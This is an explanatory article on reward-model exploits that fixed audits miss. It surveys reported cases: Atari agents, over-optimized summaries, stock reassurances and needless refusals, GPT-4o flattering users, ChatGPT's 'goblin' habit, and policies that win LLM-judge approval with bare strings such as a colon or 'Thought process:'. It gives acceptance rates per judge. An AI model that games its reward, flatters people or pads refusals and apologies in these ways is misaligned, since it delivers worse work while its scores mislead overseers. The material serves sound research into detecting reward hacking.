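# Reward model exploits that lie outside any fixed set of audited responses

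## What is an audit of a reward model, and when does an exploit lie outside it?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. To train a language model, developers score its responses with the reward model and use an algorithm to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, some responses score higher than they should, and training tends to push the language model toward them. Auditors look for such errors by running the reward model on a fixed set of responses. An exploit lies outside the audit when the trained language model gets a high score for something bad that the audit did not catch, from an odd verbal habit to gibberish.

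### How a score steers training

The policy is the language model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution that gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x). The reference policy is the model from which training starts and from which the policy's drift is measured. A language model gives almost every string of text some probability, but for most strings that probability is tiny. Loosely, the support of a distribution is the set of responses to which it gives more than negligible probability.

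Reward models are usually trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed hired labellers two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They released more than 64,000 of these comparisons. They then gave a language model an output layer that returns a single number, and trained it until the summary people had chosen tended to get the higher number. This training assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores.

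Reinforcement learning comes next. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Nobody supplies a correct answer to copy, so the policy reaches high scores by trial. The standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, has two terms:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score r(x, y) over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second term penalizes drift from the reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is measured in nats and is zero when the policy equals the reference policy. At 6 nats, a typical response is roughly 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. The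 coefficient β is the penalty per nat.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) starts from the exact solution to the objective. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, if one response scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A string that the reference policy would practically never write can therefore become the ideal policy's usual answer if its score is high enough.

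Engineers added the penalty because they expected problems if the policy moved far from its starting point. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used it to keep the policy from moving too far. Stiennon and colleagues used it to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw during training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's report on InstructGPT, the penalty applies at every token, the word fragment that language models read and write. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that the policy may drift into gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

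Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from a model and keep the one with the highest score. This selection also shifts the distribution of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the size of the shift as log N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses. Best-of-N can only return a response that the model wrote in N attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can shift the distribution much further because each step builds on the one before.

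The score can also come from a model without a numerical output layer, such as an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses in words or with a yes or no, following a prompt or after fine-tuning. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such grades into rewards in several ways. In one, the judge gives each response a mark from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. In another, the judge answers yes or no to each item on a checklist written for the policy's prompt, typically 7 to 20 items long, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies. In both cases, training still pushes the policy to increase a numerical reward.

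That number is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the gold reward. Human judgement is too expensive to consult at every step, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward, trained smaller proxies on its choices, and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Training past that turning point is overoptimization. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on the data it was trained on. Overoptimization instead comes from a flaw in the training target, the proxy reward.

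*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on samples from the base policy, the policy before optimization. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimized policy gets less true reward than the base policy did. Because the correlation is measured only on the base policy's behaviour, a proxy can meet the requirement and still fail on the optimized policy's behaviour.

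### What a fixed audit measures

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 prompts with two responses each and asks people which response in each pair is better. She runs the reward model over all 2,000 responses. If the response people chose gets the higher score in 870 pairs, the reward model's accuracy is 87%. She then counts the words in every response, grades how much it flatters the user, counts its headings and bullet points, and computes how strongly each measure correlates with the score. A strong correlation with length among equally good answers would suggest that the reward model rewards padding.

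The prompts and responses are her audit set, and the distribution they come from is the audit distribution. Her findings depend only on the 2,000 scores, so two reward models that give those responses the same scores get the same audit result, however much they differ on all other text.

Published audits are larger and more careful versions of this. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts. Most have one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. The best reward model in the comparison scored 84.1%. The responses come from 20 language models or from people, and the wrong ones contain ordinary errors such as a false fact, a missed instruction or an off-topic answer.

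Other audits test for particular biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), using 100 queries for each. For each query, a language model rewrote a response to show more of the feature while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. The researchers then compared the reward models' scores with the majority vote of three human judges. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon, but only about 15% of the time on list structure, since people liked the lists too. In the same test, LLM judges favoured the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of cases, while people favoured it in about half.

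An audit of this kind can catch errors that nobody intended. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers. The oldest rewarded verbosity, as expected from earlier work, but several newer ones penalized it so much that they scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length and had overcorrected. Accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

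Fixed audits do find real faults, but the responses used in training come from the policy, not the audit distribution, and the policy changes as training goes on. Lamparth and colleagues call the distribution of prompts and responses that a policy produces the policy-induced distribution. They class the headline scores of three widely used benchmarks, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, as measurements on the audit distribution alone.

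### Two ways for an exploit to escape

An unseen exploit is a low-quality response that scores high but that the audit missed. The audit can miss it because the response was not in the audited set, or because the response was in the set but the audit didn't measure the relevant feature.

A response can be missing from an audit because auditors collect answers that a person or a competent language model might plausibly give. Their sets rarely include degenerate output, meaning text that has collapsed into repetition, fragments, near-emptiness or gibberish. The reward model still scores one word repeated two hundred times, as it does any string. If such text also lies outside the support of the reward model's training data, no human choice has directly informed that score. The gap between proxy and gold reward on such responses is extrapolation error. Our auditor would not find this error by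 adding columns to her table, because the table has no row for the response.

With an unmeasured feature the row exists and the column is missing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case. A reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT also favoured metaphors about creatures: in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. Such words turned up in perfectly fluent answers, and a simple count would have exposed the pattern, but no one had a reason to count goblins until users and staff noticed how many there were. (One goblin does no harm, as OpenAI points out. The loss of quality is in the repetition.)

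The distinction matters for the remedy. If a feature is unmeasured, the remedy is a longer or cleverer list of features, and such lists have grown. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks used in *BiasReducer* (2026), covers seven superficial qualities, including an air of authority, assertiveness and sentiment. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates its own list. It samples 50 pairs, proposes explanations for the reward model's scores, and keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with the human choice and editing the responses accordingly moves the scores as predicted. A method like this might well have found the goblins. But it still starts from sampled pairs, so if none of them contains degenerate text, it has no scores for such text to explain.

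Some exploits are borderline cases, in which the audit measures the right feature but over too narrow a range. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which the longer answer was always better. It learns that longer is always better, which stops being true somewhere beyond the lengths in the data. An auditor who measures length on answers of 50 to 400 words may find nothing wrong, because longer answers really are better within that range and the audit has no 3,000-word answers that would show the error.

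### Measured biases that training amplifies

A bias that an audit has found and that training then makes worse is not an escape of either kind. Length is the standard example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.72 between score and length in a reward model for answering questions from web sources. Reinforcement learning against that model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when they compared answers of similar length. The outcome was bad, but anyone who had seen the correlation could have guessed that answers would get longer.

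There is a mathematical reason why such guesses work. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider any feature g of a response, such as whether it endorses a user's false belief. When β is large, so that the policy stays near its starting point, training changes the average of g by approximately

Cov(g, r) / β

with the covariance taken over responses from the reference policy. For a yes-or-no feature this comes down to comparing two averages. If responses with the feature score higher on average than responses without it, light training produces more of them. An auditor who samples from the reference policy can estimate this in advance.

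The approximation breaks down as β shrinks, because the exact formula weights each response by exp(r/β), so rare, very high scores come to dominate. Suppose plain answers all score 0 and flattering answers score −0.1, except for one in 10,000 that scores 15. Flattering answers are worse on average, and at β = 10 training makes them slightly rarer. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 328 because of that one response in 10,000. The auditor measured the right feature and got its average right, but her forecast has the wrong sign. This failure belongs with the missing responses because she lacked the high-scoring response, even though flattery was on her list.

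Training does not always exploit a known bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an LLM judge by adding a bonus whenever a response contained, for instance, certain words or praise of itself. They trained a small language model against the judge in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the planted bias in six. They suspect that in the other two, the rewarded behaviour was too rare in that kind of task for the policy to come across it in time. In the six settings, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478 of training, and later for behaviours that seldom accompanied good answers. Even a complete list of biases would therefore not be enough to predict which of them a given policy will find, or when.

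For length, a fixed set gives decent warning as long as training doesn't change the policy much. Exploits in responses that nobody collected are harder to anticipate. Whether a measurement on a fixed set can predict them depends on how reward models score text unlike their training data, how rare the highest-scoring bad responses are under the reference policy, and how far training moves the policy from that reference.

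## What strange outputs has training against reward models produced?

Researchers have reported strange results of training against learned rewards since 2017. Most accounts are short, often a paragraph or a figure caption in a paper about something else, and several omit the reward score. But most give enough detail to tell whether an audit would have lacked the response itself or the right way to measure it.

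### Game-playing agents with a frozen reward

The earliest cases come from video games, where exploits are easy to spot because the game's own score can serve as the gold reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games without showing them the score. Their method fits a reward predictor to choices between pairs of clips, each a second or two long. Normally the comparisons continue throughout training, so the predictor keeps learning from the agent's current behavior.

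"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a test in which the reward predictor learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error was not the cause, because the comparisons were based on the true game score. The predictor had learned from early, clumsy play, so it captured only part of what the score rewards.

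In *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) took reward models from the end of successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In some games the new agents collected plenty of predicted reward but little real score. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key, the agent kept moving toward the key without picking it up.

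That reward model had already helped to train a competent agent. During that first run, though, new comparisons kept correcting the model on whatever the agent did, and the new agent behaved in ways the first had not. The reward model would probably have scored well in an audit on clips of the first agent, but in both games those clips would not have included the relevant behaviour.

### Summaries, reassurances and "Javascript"

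Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overtrained their summarizer against a reward model. They trained policies to different distances from the reference policy and had labellers judge the summaries. One Reddit post came from a 28-year-old who wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. At a KL divergence of 9 nats, the summary described the question plainly. At 260 nats, it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with a crude demand to change an unspecified policy. The summary of a post about a problem at work was almost identical, with the same misspelt verb and closing demand.

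The reward model scored such summaries highly, but the labellers disliked them. The summaries keep the subject of the post and cram in causes and consequences, which a good summary might mention, but in a telegraphic style that nobody uses. At a KL divergence of 260 nats, a typical response is about 10¹¹³ times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy. Nobody collecting summaries from people or ordinary models would have found one, so this is a clear case of a missing response.

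In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two responses according to written principles, trained a reward model on those choices, and trained a policy against it. Over-trained policies responded too harshly to harmful requests and added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of these responses. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage harsh answers. When the labelling model reasoned step by step, its choices were nearly certain, so they also limited its stated confidence to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

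The reassurance is fluent and may even be a good reply to someone in distress, so a labeller who read one such answer would have little reason to mark it down. The fault shows only when somebody reads many answers together, and an audit that grades responses one at a time does not measure how often a phrase recurs across them.

At the other extreme, Lambert's *Lecture 9* quotes an output that repeats the word "Javascript" over and over, as one of the signs of over-optimization in early chat models. Lambert doesn't name the model or give the prompt, the score or who found the output, so it is weak evidence about how such collapses happen. He does mention repeating rare tokens as one way a policy can exploit accidents of reward model training, which would be consistent with this output. If a reward model did score that string highly, an ordinary audit would have missed it because the audited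 responses would have included nothing like it.

Lambert's list also includes over-apologizing and needless refusals. In 2023, Llama 2 Chat became notorious for refusing to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the training method for that. The developers' guidelines for training data favoured caution, and system prompts also contributed. A reward model that scores refusals highly because its developers asked for refusals is working as intended.

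### Flattery in production, and small judges

In April 2025, an exploit of this kind reached ChatGPT's users after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using a reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model validated nearly anything. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, it called the claim "incredibly powerful". OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

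According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, the new signal overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trial comparisons preferred the new model. Expert testers said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no pre-deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The omission is embarrassing because researchers had been publishing on sycophancy for years, and it shows that a company's release checks can miss a feature the field already knows about.

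Policies have also learned to exploit LLM judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a policy collapse to bare openings such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct answers. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports more varied exploits by a policy trained to write a person's next turn in a conversation, with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the judge. The policy wrote implausibly long monologues, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. It also hedged by putting several alternative replies in parentheses when only one could be right. After the researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

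All of these exploits worked less well on a much stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Opus. This is encouraging, but training used only the small judge because the strong one was too expensive. A policy trained against the strong judge might have learned to exploit different weaknesses.

Reward models that write out their reasoning can produce the same kinds of strange outputs during their own training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of responses and rewarded it when its critiques resembled human ones. The first measure of resemblance counted how many of the human points the model covered, so the model wrote far too many critiques. After the researchers changed the measure, the model repeatedly wrote the same critique late in training, and its reward for resemblance rose while its reward for the final verdict fell. The researchers had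 to instruct the program that computed resemblance to check for repeated arguments first.

### Apologies

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) describes an ordinary reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologize persistently, its reward became inflated, and the training run collapsed.

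The only account of this is a figure caption, which gives no scores and doesn't name the reward model used in that run. Refusals of harmful requests often open with an apology, so where people prefer the refusal, the preferred answer also contains the apology. A reward model could easily learn to reward the apology itself. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes similar outputs among its examples of exploited reward. One of them, which the researchers label overly cautious, apologizes for not giving advice on self-harm and then gives tips for managing time.

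The apology bias seems to involve a feature that nobody measured, since an auditor could have caught it by counting apologies in answers to harmless questions. The apologies, which persisted until training collapsed, may also have gone well beyond any response in an audit set, but the caption doesn't show how far.

Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of exploitation in the policy's internal activations. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight that did not. The activations had an average similarity of 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups, so the groups differ measurably. Because people had sorted the responses first, the result does not show that the method would find an exploit nobody had recognized.

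### The goblins

OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin" is the fullest public record of an unseen exploit. It begins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff started checking for particular verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

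Users and staff noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, a few months later. A second analysis traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could pick in ChatGPT. Its instructions, placed before the conversation, asked for playful language and enthusiasm for science. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

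The instructions explained some of this, but mentions of goblins had also been increasing from one model to the next, which suggested that training was involved. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The comparison suggested that the source was the reward for the Nerdy style, which tended to be higher for outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, or whether the reward came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge.

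The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same policy produces both kinds of answer, so a change that training makes in one setting can carry over to the other.

Reused data offered a second route. Developers often take a model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Rewarded answers contained goblins, so goblins became more common in the outputs. Some of those outputs became examples, and further training on them taught the habit by imitation, with no reward for creatures needed at that stage. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be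 legitimate.)

The evidence for this loop is good but indirect. Two curves rise together and a dataset contains the words, but OpenAI describes no comparison run that removed only the Nerdy reward. A smaller case supports the idea that habits spread beyond what training rewards. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents in a multiplayer game earned 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases and learned to send duplicates. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

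OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to reduce these mentions. Removing a faulty reward does not remove its effects from training data that earlier models have already generated.

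The bias had been easy to measure all along, but nobody had listed "goblin" as a feature to check. Auditors check for length, flattery and formatting because people have complained about those before.

An auditor could in principle test every word, but a reward for playful language ought to favour some words over others, so the test would return many harmless differences. Somebody would then have to separate the tics from the legitimate uses, as OpenAI did with "frog". An audit set of ordinary answers might also contain too few uses of "goblin" for a comparison. OpenAI discovered the problem in training outputs, after the reward had already made the word common.

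### Gibberish that no reward model favoured

A strange output doesn't prove that a reward model scores such outputs highly. The company Zyphra found stray characters in the reasoning of ZAYA1-8B, a small model for mathematics and code. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) shows a rare foreign character or an unused entry from the model's vocabulary suddenly appearing in reasoning about brackets and underscores. The reasoning then continues mostly unaffected.

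The gibberish starts by chance, because a language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. At the points where gibberish appeared, the three most likely tokens typically held about 70% of the probability, and the most likely one was usually a sensible continuation, often "the". Much of the remaining probability was spread over a huge number of very unlikely tokens, so there was a real chance that the model would pick one of them.

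Reinforcement learning can then make the accident more frequent. In the main stages of ZAYA1-8B's training, nearly all the reward came from automatic checks, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. A response in the first stage was typically about 17,600 tokens long. If one of those tokens is a stray Tibetan character and the answer is correct, the algorithm raises the probability of the whole response, including the stray character, which did not contribute to the reward. Washbourne and colleagues found that gibberish was likely to reinforce itself in this way.

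The remedy, min-p sampling, supports this explanation. It excludes tokens whose probability is tiny compared with that of the most likely token. In the most degraded test checkpoint, a detector flagged 19.9% of responses for gibberish, and a min-p threshold of 10⁻⁵ cut that to 0.1%. If a reward model had given some odd character a high score, training would have tended to make that character a likely choice, and the filter would not have removed it. The scores did not favour the gibberish, so even the most careful audit of the reward model would have found nothing.

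Hand-written rules can also produce strange text. *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded models for longer reasoning about charts, and some models filled the space with line breaks. The paper phased in the length reward and gave zero to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row. People can read a hand-written rule, unlike a learned reward model, so they can predict without an audit set that this one rewards padding.

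### How people found them

| Case | What training optimized | What came out | Who or what exposed it | Why an audit would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Predictor trained on early play | Endless Pong rallies | True game score | Response missing |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Frozen reward model from a finished run | Approaching a key without taking it | True game score | Response missing |
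| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Reward model for summaries | Garbled, near-identical summaries | Labellers | Response missing |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Reward model trained partly on AI choices | Stock reassurances | Researchers | Feature unmeasured |
| "Javascript", early chat model (Lambert) | Not specified | One word repeated | Not specified | Response missing, if it scored high |
| GPT-4o, 2025 (Lambert) | Reward model trained on user ratings, among other rewards | Flattery | Expert testers, then users | Feature unmeasured |
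| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Reward model | Persistent apologies | Not specified | Probably feature unmeasured |
| Goblins, 2025–26 (OpenAI) | Reward for a Nerdy style | Creature metaphors | Users and staff | Feature unmeasured |
| Washbourne and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly automatic checks of answers | Stray characters in reasoning | Researchers, with a detector | Reward did not favour it |

No audit of the reward model on fixed responses exposed the problem in any of these accounts. The cases show what such audits can miss, but not how often, because they are a skewed sample. When an audit catches a fault before training, the developers can fix it, and there is no strange output to report. Researchers also publish funny and dramatic failures more readily than dull ones.

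Where we know how an exploit was found, either a true game score revealed it or people noticed it in the trained policy's outputs. Some developers now automate part of that checking. During ZAYA1-8B's training, Washbourne and colleagues ran a compression program over the outputs, because repetitive text compresses unusually well. If any stretch shrank to less than 5% of its original size, the whole response scored zero, even when its final answer was correct. This check would presumably have caught the "Javascript" outputs but missed the goblins.

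A monitor has to look at many responses together to detect habits of style. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o batches of a policy's responses and asked it to grade them for damaged text, such as repeated tokens, and stylistic regularities, such as shared openings. The smallest policy, Qwen3-0.6B, opened nearly every response with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a formula such as "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, so a check for lies would have passed them. The researchers suspect that the opening earned a high reward whatever came after it. Llama policies showed only mild habits, such as opening with "Certainly".

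The problem persists with newer training methods. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write fiction, using a judge that graded the stories against a fixed checklist. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories did not consistently improve when compared with the untrained model's. They also report that models trained on their own judgements inserted non-English tokens into stories.

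Even so, most of the recent exploits of learned rewards are readable text with something wrong in it. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) similarly concludes that exploits in earlier research mostly relied on superficial features of meaningful language. The paper's own gibberish came from a deliberate search. Published cases of complete collapse into nonsense are rarer, perhaps partly because developers stop a run when they see it.

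## Why did language-model judges accept a colon as a correct answer?

When a question has a known answer, developers can have a language model check each response against it. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, then outputs yes or no, and a yes earns the policy a reward of 1. In 2025, two research groups reported policies that had learned to get a yes without answering the question, although checking against a reference answer looks safer than asking for a mark out of ten without one.

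### The run that collapsed

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times larger, as the judge. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the reference policy rose sharply.

The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar openers made up most of the rest. The judge marked about 90% of these replies as correct.

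An accepted opener and a correct solution both get a reward of 1. The judge accepted the opener about nine times in ten, so the opener had a higher expected reward on any question that the policy would answer correctly less often than that.

The run did include a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, but a penalty that small does little against a short string. Suppose the reference policy writes a bare opener and stops once in a million responses. A policy that always does this has a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which costs 0.14 against a reward of 1. (This ignores the rescaling of rewards that the run also used.)

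### Ten strings that answer nothing

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges. They chose ten strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each string as the response to about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. Two cover general reasoning, and three cover mathematics at grade-school (GSM8K), high-school (MATH) and olympiad level (AIME). The false positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge marked the string correct.

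For the colon, the rates in per cent were:

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR (general) | NaturalReasoning (general) | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 77.2 | 80.7 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2 | 66.7 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 29.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 12.1 | 24.4 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 16.9 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 53.6 | 50.2 |

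The stronger commercial judges did much better on some benchmarks, but which ones varied by judge. Averaged over all ten strings, o1 accepted the string as correct on 0.4% of the olympiad questions and 17.6% of the grade-school ones, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 28.2% and 4.7%. An auditor who had tried these strings on Claude with the first set of general questions would have seen an average acceptance rate of 0.7% and might reasonably have stopped testing.

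Judges often accepted opening phrases at higher rates than punctuation. GPT-4o accepted the sentence about solving the problem step by step as a correct answer to 53.6% of GSM8K questions, and o1 accepted it for 37.3%.

Ordinary tests did not reveal this problem. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a public benchmark for judges of this kind. On 500 responses, its agreement with human graders was 0.88 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Yet it accepted the ten strings 66.8% of the time on average. The ordinary tests contained genuine attempts at answers, which the judge graded well. As with the other exploits, the audit set did not include the responses that fooled the judge.

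Strings beyond these ten also work. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones that a language model represents similarly to the English openers, and tried a few of the closest on GPT-4o. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer on half of GSM8K, and even "mental process" on 16.1%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys research into deliberate attacks on judges, but in the collapsed run the policy arrived at the openers without anyone designing them, because the judge rewarded them.

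### Answering the wrong question

A numerical reward model maps any string to a number, and its number for a colon depends on how the function it learned happens to extend beyond its training data. A language-model judge instead has to determine whether the response's final answer matches the reference, which presupposes that the response contains a final answer, and a colon doesn't.

As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a colon on nine in ten grade-school problems, even though its instructions were to say no if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

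Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes worked out its own answer and compared that, instead of the response, with the reference. A competent judge's answer will usually match the reference, so the judge says yes whatever the response contains.

If this explanation is right, a judge that isn't given the question should stop making the mistake. The researchers removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least for that judge in mathematics. On NaturalReasoning, though, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the errors there must have another cause as well. And in open-ended subjects, a judge often needs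 the question to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

Removing the question does not reliably fix the problem in mathematics either. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of 471 problems with a prompt that leaves the question out. With Zhao and colleagues' question-free prompt, which is worded differently, the same model had accepted it on only 12% of MATH. The problems differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap. A false positive rate applies to a judge and its prompt together, so an audit that changes the wording may be measuring a different reward.

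This failure is milder in one respect than a numerical reward model's. A yes always gives a reward of 1, so a colon can at most tie with a correct solution, whereas a numerical model can score an exploit above every good answer. A developer can also rewrite a judge's prompt in minutes, without retraining anything. But the collapsed run shows that a tie is enough for the policy to adopt the exploit when it gets a yes more reliably than real attempts at a solution do.

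### Larger judges, reasoning and votes

Within the Qwen2.5 family, using a larger model as the judge did not reliably fix the problem. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but it agreed poorly with human graders (a kappa of 0.10), so its rejections mean little. The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted far more of the strings. The false positive rate was low again at 7 and 14 billion, where agreement with human graders was good, but it rose at 32 and 72 billion.

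Zhao and colleagues guess that the smallest model compares text literally, the next two match it loosely, the middle sizes compare answers properly, and the largest solve the problem themselves. They recommend mid-sized judges, but that advice may not apply beyond Qwen, since LLaMA3-8B averaged 76.9% while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.6%.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. The researchers had four judges reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. For Qwen2.5-72B, this cut the false positive rate on the first set of general questions from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, while LLaMA3-8B improved greatly on AIME. The increases may have occurred because reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to solve the problem itself.

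Voting only removes errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a judge accepts a colon with probability 0.3 on each try, a majority vote over five tries accepts it with probability 0.16. If the judge accepts it with probability 0.7, the vote accepts it with probability 0.84. So voting reduces errors when the judge usually rejects the colon, but increases them when it usually accepts it.

### Training the judge to say no

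Zhao and colleagues addressed the failure by training the judge on examples of it, as developers also do with numerical reward models. They started from a dataset of 160,000 responses that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had labeled yes or no. Their policy had exploited this same judge, but the responses in the dataset were ordinary ones, on which the judge is reliable.

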